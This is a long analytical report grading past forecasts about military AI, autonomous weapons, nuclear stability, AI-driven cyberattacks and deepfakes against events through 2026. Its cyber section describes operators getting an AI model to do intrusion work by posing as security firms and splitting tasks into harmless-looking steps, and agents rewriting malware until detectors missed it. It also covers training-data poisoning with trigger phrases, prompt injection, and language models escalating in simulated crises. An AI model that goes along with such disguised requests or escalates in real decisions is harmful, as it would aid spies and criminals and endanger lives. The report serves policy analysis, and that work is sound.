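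Allen and Chan supported the scenario with a Russian plan for remote-controlled and autonomous platforms to make up 30% of the country's combat power by 2030. This was Russia's goal, but they offered it as evidence of where armies were heading, and most readers would have taken it as a rough forecast, so it is graded here as a borrowed one. It is not yet due, but it leans towards "held", because the wording includes remote control and Vladimir Putin said that Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. The grade depends on how "combat power" is measured, and there is no agreed unit. Russia has probably passed 30% already if the measure is casualties inflicted, but it is nowhere near 30% if the measure is the share of brigades or vehicles without crews.

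The scenario in which robotic assassination becomes common and hard to trace has not come about so far. Such attacks are still rare, and governments usually work out who was responsible. In November 2020 Israeli agents killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist, with a machine gun mounted on a parked truck. An operator outside the country fired it by satellite link, and according to the *New York Times*, software corrected the aim for the signal delay. A year later, unknown attackers sent armed drones to the home of Iraq's prime minister, who survived.

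Allen and Chan also imagined that military power would become separate from population size. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, described a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold because the army is outnumbered. That is close to the scenario, but Ukraine still needs many people. It lowered the age of conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024, and its drones need pilots, mechanics and drivers. It also needs foreign money, such as the 1.2 billion euros that the European Union paid out for drones and missiles in a single instalment in October 2026. Drones have let Ukraine hold off a larger country for longer than most people expected, but Russia has used its size to build huge numbers of them too.

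Allen and Chan warned that fast autonomous systems could cause a military "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Two opposing sets of weapons might escalate in the same way. No such case is publicly known, and there are few places where one could happen because a person still starts most attacks. The first case is most likely to involve interceptor drones, since both sides have reason to remove slow human decisions from air battles. The warning can't be checked because it only described what could happen.

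### The American directive and the idea of a ban

Allen and Chan wrote that the Defense Department had restricted autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use lethal force, and that other countries might not do the same. The department set these restrictions in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The Belfer account of the directive is accurate but easy to misread. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some kinds, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

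The restriction on semi-autonomous weapons matters most for today's drones. Under the 2012 text, an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not attack a target that no operator had selected. Terminal guidance meets this rule because the pilot has already selected the target. A drone that searches for a target after losing its link violates the rule unless officials have approved it as an autonomous weapon.

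Allen himself later tried to correct the common misreading in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), which explains that the policy neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop. The passage in the Belfer report gets no grade because it describes a policy of the time.

The Belfer report's firmest statement about arms control was "Preventing expanded military use of AI is likely impossible." This proved correct, as every major military power uses more AI than in 2017 and no treaty limits it. The claim was fairly safe, since campaigners at the time mostly wanted to ban autonomous weapons and did not expect to stop all military AI. Whether states could ban autonomous weapons is a harder question. Allen and Chan called outright bans unrealistic, and the NSCAI's *Final Report* took a similar view in 2021.

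The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for two main reasons. They argued that well-designed systems can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use. They also saw no way to verify a ban, and wrote that commitments from countries such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones".

The war in Ukraine has strengthened the argument that limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles. A software update could let it choose which vehicle to attack, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference.

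The 1899 ban on bombing from the air, which Allen and Chan used as their analogy, looks like a closer precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons than the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Supporters of a ban can cite the laser treaty as evidence that treaties sometimes work without perfect inspection, since no army has used such lasers widely since. But blinding lasers offered little military advantage, whereas terminal guidance lets a drone hit its target despite jamming.

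Governments have moved slowly towards rules. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia among those against. The main talks in Geneva work by consensus, so any major power can block a text. No treaty banning these weapons is in force. The NSCAI's claim about empty promises can't be checked, because Russia and China have not made the promises it concerns.

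### AI in combat and the three views in the CRS report

CRS made fewer predictions about autonomous weapons. It described them as systems that mostly did not exist yet and reported a belief that they would let armies fight where an enemy had cut or jammed communications. This was a good account of why they would matter, since jamming is the main reason Ukraine and Russia put AI on drones, and the same pressure may lead to full autonomy. The claim partly held, because the weapons that now work despite jamming are mostly not lethal autonomous weapons, and drones controlled through fibre-optic cables do so without any AI. On a generous reading, CRS identified the right mechanism, and whether these weapons meet the definition of lethal autonomous weapons is a detail.

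Hoadley and Lucas sorted opinions on AI's effect on combat into three groups. People who expected a minimal effect thought that AI's safety problems might be impossible to solve, or that current methods would reach their limits within about ten years. The evolutionary view was that AI would make armies considerably more effective without changing who does the fighting. The revolutionary view was that decisions would be made at machine speed and large numbers of autonomous systems would do much of what soldiers do.

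The minimal view has proved wrong. Sayler reported in November 2019 that the American military had already used AI in Iraq and Syria. Its best-known project there, Maven, used software to find objects in drone video. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes that February.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli army program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. Sources said that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and that the army knew that about 10% of the names were mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check each target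 independently.

If the account is right, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under any of the usual definitions, since a person approved each strike and a pilot dropped the bomb. But a person who has 20 seconds to approve a strike is hardly choosing the target. Most of the late-2010s debate was about the machines that fire, though strikes on targets listed by software may have killed more people so far than any machine that fires on its own.

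Drones have revolutionized combat, but AI's own contribution was still closer to evolutionary in 2026. Ukrainian officials expect this to change, and AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported a forecast that unified networks of AI systems would speed up battlefield decisions in the coming years. The majority view in the CRS report, that AI's effect would be at least evolutionary, was correct, but it covered such a wide range of outcomes that it deserves little credit.

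### How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

The debate about drones is mostly about whether a person or a machine decides to fire. In a 2018 RAND study, Geist and Lohn argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it controlled no weapons. They looked ahead to 2040, so most of their claims cannot be settled yet.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable because everyone knows where they are, so Russia and China put many of theirs on trucks that move around. An attacker has to hit a truck that may have driven off since anyone last saw it. If it travels at speed v, and a time t passes between the last sighting and the weapon's arrival, the truck can be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If one weapon destroys everything within a distance r, a rough minimum for the number of weapons is:

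n ≈ (vt / r)²

The area an attacker must cover grows with the square of the flight time. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be up to about 7 kilometres away after ten minutes and 20 kilometres away after thirty, so the attacker needs nine times as many weapons. RAND's more detailed model gave similar results. With a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do it. Even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away.

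AI could shorten the time needed to find and hit a launcher by spotting it in satellite or drone images faster than analysts can. It can't do much about the missile's flight time, so the attacker also needs weapons near the target. Geist and Lohn saw some hope in this, because states could agree not to base such weapons near each other's launchers, and could check that more easily than limits on software.

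Tracking can be dangerous even if it does not work, because a government that fears losing its missiles may put them on hair-trigger alert, build more of them, or use them first in a crisis. Geist and Lohn thought a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does, and the workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible.

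The participants fell roughly into three camps. "Complacents" thought poor data and good decoys would keep AI from upsetting the balance, even by 2040. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset it, or that enemies would believe it could, and some of them wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions entirely. "Subversionists" pointed out that an enemy can trick AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. That possibility could reassure a state that trusts its ability to hide, or embolden one that thinks it can fool an early-warning system.

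The best evidence so far comes from 1 June 2025, when Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases that housed long-range bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Some were types that can carry nuclear weapons. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and the Ukrainian security service said software could take over if the signal failed.

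The raid supports Geist and Lohn's point that cheap conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces from close range. It is weaker evidence about tracking, because the bombers were parked in the open at known bases. Russia replied with conventional strikes, which a Complacent could find reassuring. An Alarmist could answer that the raid left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, and that the next one might not.

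Subversion also looks viable. Russian crews had been laying car tyres on the wings of their bombers, which Moore said makes it hard for many image-recognition programs to recognise them as planes. Geist and Lohn thought that subversion would remain effective "for a long time to come", and nothing since 2018 suggests otherwise.

The other danger they discussed was an AI adviser. They expected that no American launcher would come under autonomous control, but that leaders would rely more and more on AI advice, including in decisions about escalation. Participants disagreed about whether leaders would ever accept such advice, and the disagreement seemed to be partly generational, with younger people more comfortable with the idea. A nuclear adviser would have no real data to learn from, since there has never been a nuclear exchange. But it could also reduce human error or catch false alarms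 like the one in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models in a simulated crisis. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and models may behave differently in a simulation with no real deaths than in a real crisis. The experiment still illustrates Geist and Lohn's worry about unearned trust, because a model can give fluent advice on a subject where nobody can test whether the advice is good.

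The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and Britain and France have made similar commitments. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control in Lima on 16 November 2024. The NSCAI had recommended in 2021 that the United States seek this commitment from both China and Russia. Russia was not part of the Lima statement, which is not binding and has no means of verification.

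These promises support the forecast that launchers would not be put under autonomous control. They do not cover the advice and warnings that reach a leader before the decision, where Geist and Lohn saw most of the risk. Under the Lima statement, a president who had ten minutes to decide using AI assessments would still count as being in control.

Two of the scenarios that opened the first RAND workshop are also closer to reality. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, though it is still far smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. Neither development had much to do with AI, but both would make states more alarmed by improvements in tracking the launchers they depend on.

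| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Falling prices will bring robotic weapons to poorer states and armed groups (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Terrorist groups will probably make increasing use of autonomous vehicles (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Partly held |
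| Belfer Center, 2017 | AI will speed up the shift from manned to unmanned combat missions (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Partly held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Swarms make some costly platforms obsolete (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Technical capability | Not checkable; partly matches events |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Autonomous weapons form the bulk of military forces (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Timing of adoption | Not checkable; does not match events so far |
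| Belfer Center, 2017 | 30% of Russian combat power remote-controlled or autonomous by 2030 (paraphrase of a borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Robotic assassination becomes common and hard to trace (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Effect on society | Not checkable; a few cases match |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Military power separates from population size (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; partly matches events |
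| Belfer Center, 2017 | Fast autonomous systems could suffer "flash crashes" (paraphrase) | Historical analogy | Technical capability | Not checkable; no known case |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | "Preventing expanded military use of AI is likely impossible" | Historical analogy | Behaviour of states | Held |
| CRS, 2018 | Autonomous weapons would allow fighting where communications are jammed (paraphrase of a borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Partly held |
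| CRS, 2018 | "at least an evolutionary if not revolutionary effect" on combat (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones" | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Not checkable |
| RAND, 2018 | "AI has significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability" by 2040 | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Not checkable |
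| RAND, 2018 | "Autonomous control is unlikely to be implemented directly" in American launchers | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| RAND, 2018 | AI will "almost certainly" gain prominence in escalation "and even launch decisions" | Trend extrapolation | Behaviour of states | Not yet due; leans towards partly held |
| RAND, 2018 | Subverting AI "likely to be an effective option for a long time" | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Not yet due; leans towards held |

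## Predictions about cyber attack and defence

Drones became cheap because their parts come from hobby shops, but hacking needs hardly any equipment, and most of its cost is skilled labour. In their 2017 Belfer report, Allen and Chan based their cyber predictions on what would happen once AI could do that work.

### The Belfer argument

Nearly all large programs contain vulnerabilities, mistakes that let an outsider do something the designers never intended. An attacker has to find one and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once inside a network, the attacker has to reach the valuable machines and copy their data without setting off an alarm. Security specialists call a group that can keep this up for months an advanced persistent threat, and most such groups work for governments.

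Allen and Chan reasoned that a shortage of skilled people limited attacks of this kind, since each person can work on only a few targets at a time. If AI automated the search for weaknesses, an attacker could buy more computing instead of training more experts, and money would become the limit. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a tool that a government had spent years developing could end up with anyone who bought or stole it.

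The argument implies that attackers would go after many more victims. An attack pays if the chance of success, p, times the value of the target, V, is greater than the cost, c. The least valuable target worth attacking is therefore:

V = c / p

If an intrusion takes $50,000 of expert time and succeeds one time in ten, it is profitable only against targets worth more than $500,000 to the attacker. If AI cuts the cost to $500, it becomes profitable against targets worth more than $5,000, which would include many dental practices. These numbers are invented, but any large fall in cost would make more targets profitable to attack.

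Allen and Chan concluded that advanced cyber intrusion may become largely automated and easy to buy on the black market. They expected powerful states to gain first and thought the long-run balance of power was unclear.

### Intrusions run mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and gave it small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked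 for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes.

The group mostly used free security tools, which fits the Belfer argument about cost. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Within a year, much smaller groups were working in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company linked one to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took sign-in tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing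 nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights another case, in which two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to look for unknown flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

Most of this evidence comes from one company, which can see only its own users and published its most notable cases. Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, which provides some outside support.

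Anthropic wrote that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, which is close to what Allen and Chan predicted. They were right that attacks would depend less on scarce skills and more on money. Running a team of AI agents is itself a skill, and in a study of 832 accounts it had banned over cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical ability does. But people can learn to direct agents much faster than they can learn to break into networks.

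Allen and Chan's prediction about the black market can't be proved wrong, because they wrote only that it may happen. It mostly matches events, although attackers didn't need a black market. They could download free software that automates each stage of an attack, and either subscribe to a model or use stolen access to one.

The prediction that powerful states would benefit first was partly correct. A state group ran the first publicly known largely autonomous cyber campaign, but criminals and a lone activist were running similar ones within a year. Intelligence agencies hide their best methods, so states may have had a longer lead than the public record shows. There is no forecast to grade for the long-run balance between attack and defence, which was only described as unclear.

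CRS and the NSCAI made broader claims. In the November 2020 update of the CRS report, Sayler wrote that AI was "likely to be a key technology in advancing military cyber operations". This was correct if spying by state services counts as military. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of the NSCAI's 2021 final report, said that machine learning had uses in every phase of an attack and "will change the nature of cyber warfare and cyber crime". This was also correct, though one could argue that only the scale and speed have changed, since criminals still want customer databases and demand ransoms for them.

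### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of vulnerabilities that developers did not know about, across every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Verifying flaws, reporting them and writing repairs had become harder than finding them, and work had piled up at those stages.

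Openwall (2026) relayed that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and knew of 97 patches, or about 6%. Many of the reports were only weeks old then, but five months into Anthropic's project, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixed findings.

VulnCheck also counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, and so doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. It cited Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl. Mythos reported five findings in curl, one of which was a true vulnerability. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

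Even if the sceptics are right about the error rate, maintainers have to read every report, true or false, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and some hospital equipment and industrial machinery never gets one. The NSCAI had this in mind when it wrote that "AI can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". The claim has held so far, but it could still fail because AI can also write patches. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

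Specialists disagree more about AI's long-run effect on cybersecurity than about its present effect. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argued that the net advantage between attackers and defenders "is not predetermined" and depends on what people develop and deploy. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reported the US National Academies' view that AI raises the danger at first but can strengthen security later, given investment and coordination.

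Public evidence suggests that attackers have gained more from AI than defenders so far, because attackers benefit from a new tool the day they get it. This is uncertain because nobody can count the attacks that better defences prevented. No AI-run attack is known to have done as much damage as NotPetya, the Russian malware that cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion in 2017, before these AI tools existed.

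The NSCAI warned that attacks would "become more damaging with AI, unless urgent federal action is taken", as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *AI technologies could be used in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, NSCAI warns*. The government took some of the steps the commissioners wanted, such as setting up a centre in 2021 to plan cyber defence with companies. But in 2026 CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* still urged organisations to harden their defences within months, which suggests that federal action fell short and the warning can be judged. It partly held, as attacks have become faster and reach more victims, but no public figure separates AI's share of the damage.

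### Letting machines defend on their own

In one of Allen and Chan's scenarios, most defenders give their machines a good deal of autonomy because people cannot keep up with attacks at machine speed. Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of US Cyber Command, expressed a similar view in 2016, when, as Sayler noted, he said that defenders without AI were "always behind the power curve".

The reports usually cited as evidence DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and patched flaws within seconds, without human help. This was weaker evidence about AI than it looked because, as CNAS (2018) pointed out, the competing systems followed hand-written rules and made little use of machine learning.

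Sayler also explained why AI appealed to defenders. Ordinary security software looks for code already known to be malicious, so a hacker can evade it by changing a small part of a program. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report automated this process. Its agents checked whether security products had flagged its malware, and rewrote the code until none did. Getting around each new detection used to take an attacker days of work, and now takes very little. The AI tools Sayler described instead learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, which should make them harder to evade this way.

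The NSCAI had predicted that malware "will be able to mutate into thousands of different forms" once inside a computer. This was partly right. The Russian group's agents rewrote their malware before delivering it, rather than after infection. In November 2025, Google's analysts described malware that used a language model to rewrite itself on the infected machine, but it was still experimental. The prediction also needed little foresight, since the commission noted that most malicious files already changed form without AI.

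The Belfer scenario partly matches events, and defenders are moving towards it. The National Academies expect AI-enabled defences to become more and more important, because essential systems would otherwise be exposed to autonomous attacks. But people still check most of the vulnerabilities that AI finds, which is one reason for the backlog of patches.

### Poisoned data, stolen models and deaths

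Allen and Chan also imagined attackers corrupting the data from which military systems learn. Twitter users had done something similar in March 2016, when they taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, to post racist messages within a day. Later research made the danger look more serious. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

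No case of a poisoned military system is publicly known, though one might well stay secret. Attacks on commercial AI more often use prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read while it works. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked prompt injection first and poisoning fourth in its 2025 list of risks for language models. The scenario partly matches events, because people do attack what AI systems read, but mostly after training.

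The other scenario about AI systems themselves was theft. Allen and Chan thought thieves would copy military and intelligence AI, putting cyberweapons in the wrong hands. Sayler borrowed their comparison with the F-35 fighter. A country that steals the plans would need years to build the aircraft, but a thief can use stolen software at once. Stolen hacking tools had already spread this way without AI. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

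Events since then match the scenario in unexpected ways. The Russian group stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent days working out how it was built. This was a theft of military AI, though not of a cyberweapon. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker stole a company's access key for an AI service and used the service for about three weeks to attack other organisations, without ever having a copy of the model.

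Rival companies can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its files. In a process called distillation, they send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own system on its answers. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar accusation against Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The NSCAI had correctly listed the theft of AI systems under "Adversarial AI", one of five threats that it said "already have been, or soon will be, developed and used" against the United States.

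Allen and Chan's most alarming cyber scenario was that states would frequently use cyberweapons to kill. This has not happened. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that delays after a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death, but the attackers were criminals who wanted money. The nearest case of deliberate killing through electronics is the exploding pagers that killed members of Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024, but Israeli agents had packed those with explosives and did not rely on hacking. Spies usually gain more from staying in a network unnoticed, and a state that wants to kill has simpler weapons, including the drones that Allen and Chan wrote about.

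CRS repeated a milder prediction from the Belfer report, that the spread of AI would increase the number of "hackable things", such as vehicles that could hurt people. The number did increase, which was easy to predict because almost every new device runs software. Sayler wrote only that lethal effects "may" follow.

### General-purpose models and restricted access

Almost everybody in this debate expected purpose-built hacking tools. The NSCAI's examples were programs trained to find vulnerabilities or hide malware, and Allen and Chan drew on cases such as nuclear weapons, where governments built the technology and kept it secret. Hardly anyone expected hacking ability to come from general-purpose models that companies were training to write code.

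In hindsight, fixing software and breaking into it are closely related skills. A programmer who fixes a bug reads the code, guesses which input will break it, writes a small test and studies the result. Someone trying to break into a system does nearly the same things but stops before the repair. Developers trained models to program by trial and error, and as the models improved at programming, they also got better at intrusion. This is why the ability appeared in several companies' products at about the same time, and why nobody can easily remove it without making the models worse at ordinary work.

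The sources also did not foresee that a developer would hold back a model because of its ability to attack computers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Mythos Preview could combine separate weaknesses into complete attacks, and that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access. A private company thus decided which organisations would get a head start in securing software.

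Whether the restriction helped depends on how far ahead of other models Mythos was. Schneier thinks it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he's right, the limited release gave defenders little extra time. Cheng and colleagues would answer that Mythos was better than other models at writing exploits, which is a different skill from finding flaws. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 can support either side. The company found no hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, which suggests that its safeguards work. But the spies and criminals it caught had managed with weaker models that anyone could use.

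| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Advanced attacks will depend less on scarce skilled labour and more on money (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Advanced intrusion may be largely automated and easy to buy on the black market (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Not checkable; mostly matches events |
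| Belfer Center, 2017 | Powerful states gain first (paraphrase) | Historical analogy | Behaviour of states | Partly held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Defenders have to give machines a good deal of autonomy (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Timing of adoption | Not checkable; partly matches events |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Attackers corrupt the training data of military systems (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Technical capability | Not checkable; partly matches events |
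| Belfer Center, 2017 | Theft of AI systems puts cyberweapons in the wrong hands (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Cost and spread | Not checkable; partly matches events |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Cyberweapons frequently used to kill (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; does not match events so far |
| CRS, 2020 | AI "likely to be a key technology in advancing military cyber operations" | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Held |
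| CRS, 2020 | AI will increase the number of "hackable things" (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Cost and spread | Held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Machine learning "will change the nature of cyber warfare and cyber crime" | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Malware "will be able to mutate into thousands of different forms" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Partly held |
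| NSCAI, 2021 | "AI can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure" | Expert consensus | Technical capability | Held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Attacks will "become more damaging with AI, unless urgent federal action is taken" (conditional warning) | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Partly held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | "Adversarial AI", including theft of AI systems, already or soon used against the United States | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Held |

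## Predictions about forged media, propaganda and intelligence analysis

In their 2017 Belfer report, Allen and Chan argued that AI would make it cheaper both to gather evidence about the world and to fake it, so intelligence agencies would have more sources than ever but more reason to doubt them. Good forgeries also help hackers, who often get into a network by fooling a person. The report's predictions about the technology have been more accurate than its predictions about how voters, editors, commanders and rebels would respond to it.

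### How cheap forgery became

Allen and Chan expected that even amateurs would soon be able to forge realistic video, audio and documents in large numbers. In 2017 the best tools were generative adversarial networks, which were hard to train and mostly produced small images of one kind of thing, such as faces.

Most image and video generators now use diffusion. Engineers add random speckle to millions of captioned pictures and train a neural network to estimate the speckle in each one. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure speckle and the user's description, then removes a little speckle at a time until a picture appears. For video, the network works on many frames together so that a face does not change from one frame to the next.

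If "soon" means within five years, the forecast period ended in July 2022. By then websites could generate portraits of people who did not exist, and GPT-3 could write a passable fake news story. Convincing video still took an expert. The fake Tom Cruise clips of 2021, for example, needed a visual-effects artist and an actor who already resembled Cruise.

Faking voices became cheap next. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in a copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraging them from voting in the primary. The magician who made the recording said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. In September 2025 Google cut the price of Veo 3, which makes eight-second video clips with matching speech, to 40 cents a second, or about $3 a clip.

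The claim partly held. Text and still pictures arrived on time, but cheap, convincing video came about three years late. If eight years counts as "soon" for such a change, the claim held fully.

The NSCAI correctly predicted that deepfakes, realistic forgeries made with AI, would be "very difficult to distinguish from authentic messages". *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people recognised fakes about 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

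Allen and Chan also predicted that forgeries would defeat some forensic tests. Sayler repeated the prediction in the 2020 CRS report and quoted an analyst who explained that a forger can train a system to get past a detector. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored about half as well on these videos as on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but worse than human forensic specialists.

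The Belfer claim held, though the word "some" made it easy to satisfy. Chatbots are not much help in detecting forgeries either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

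### Fraud and impersonation

Theft is the best-measured harm. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent the thieves about $25 million in 15 transfers. The FBI counted about $893 million in losses from AI-related complaints in 2025, roughly 4% of all internet crime losses reported to it. As a measure of theft using forged media, that total could be too low, because many victims never learn that a voice was synthetic, or too high, because it includes scams that used AI only to write messages.

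In one of the Belfer scenarios, military commanders face constant attempts at impersonation. An early case came in March 2022, when hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news channel's website in which Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2021) had discussed convincing forgeries as something that might matter "in the future". The 2023 version added the Zelensky case.

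The video was crude, and Zelensky answered it the same day with a real one. But convincing fakes soon became much easier to make. Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict could by then produce realistic fakes of enemy political and military leaders.

Diplomats and politicians have been more frequent targets than generals. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. In June 2025 an unknown person posed as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. According to Vandenbroeck, the recipients included three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, some of whom also received a voice memo imitating Rubio's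 voice.

The scenario has partly come true. Attempts have become common, but no commander is publicly known to have obeyed a forged order. Armies already check important orders with codes and set channels, a safeguard the Arup employee lacked, so a perfect copy of a general's voice is not enough to pass off a false one.

### Elections and persuasion

The elections of 2024 were the first large test of AI propaganda. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied (Vice, 2024). Much of the AI material that year was not meant to deceive. In Indonesia, for example, the Golkar party released an AI-generated video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024).

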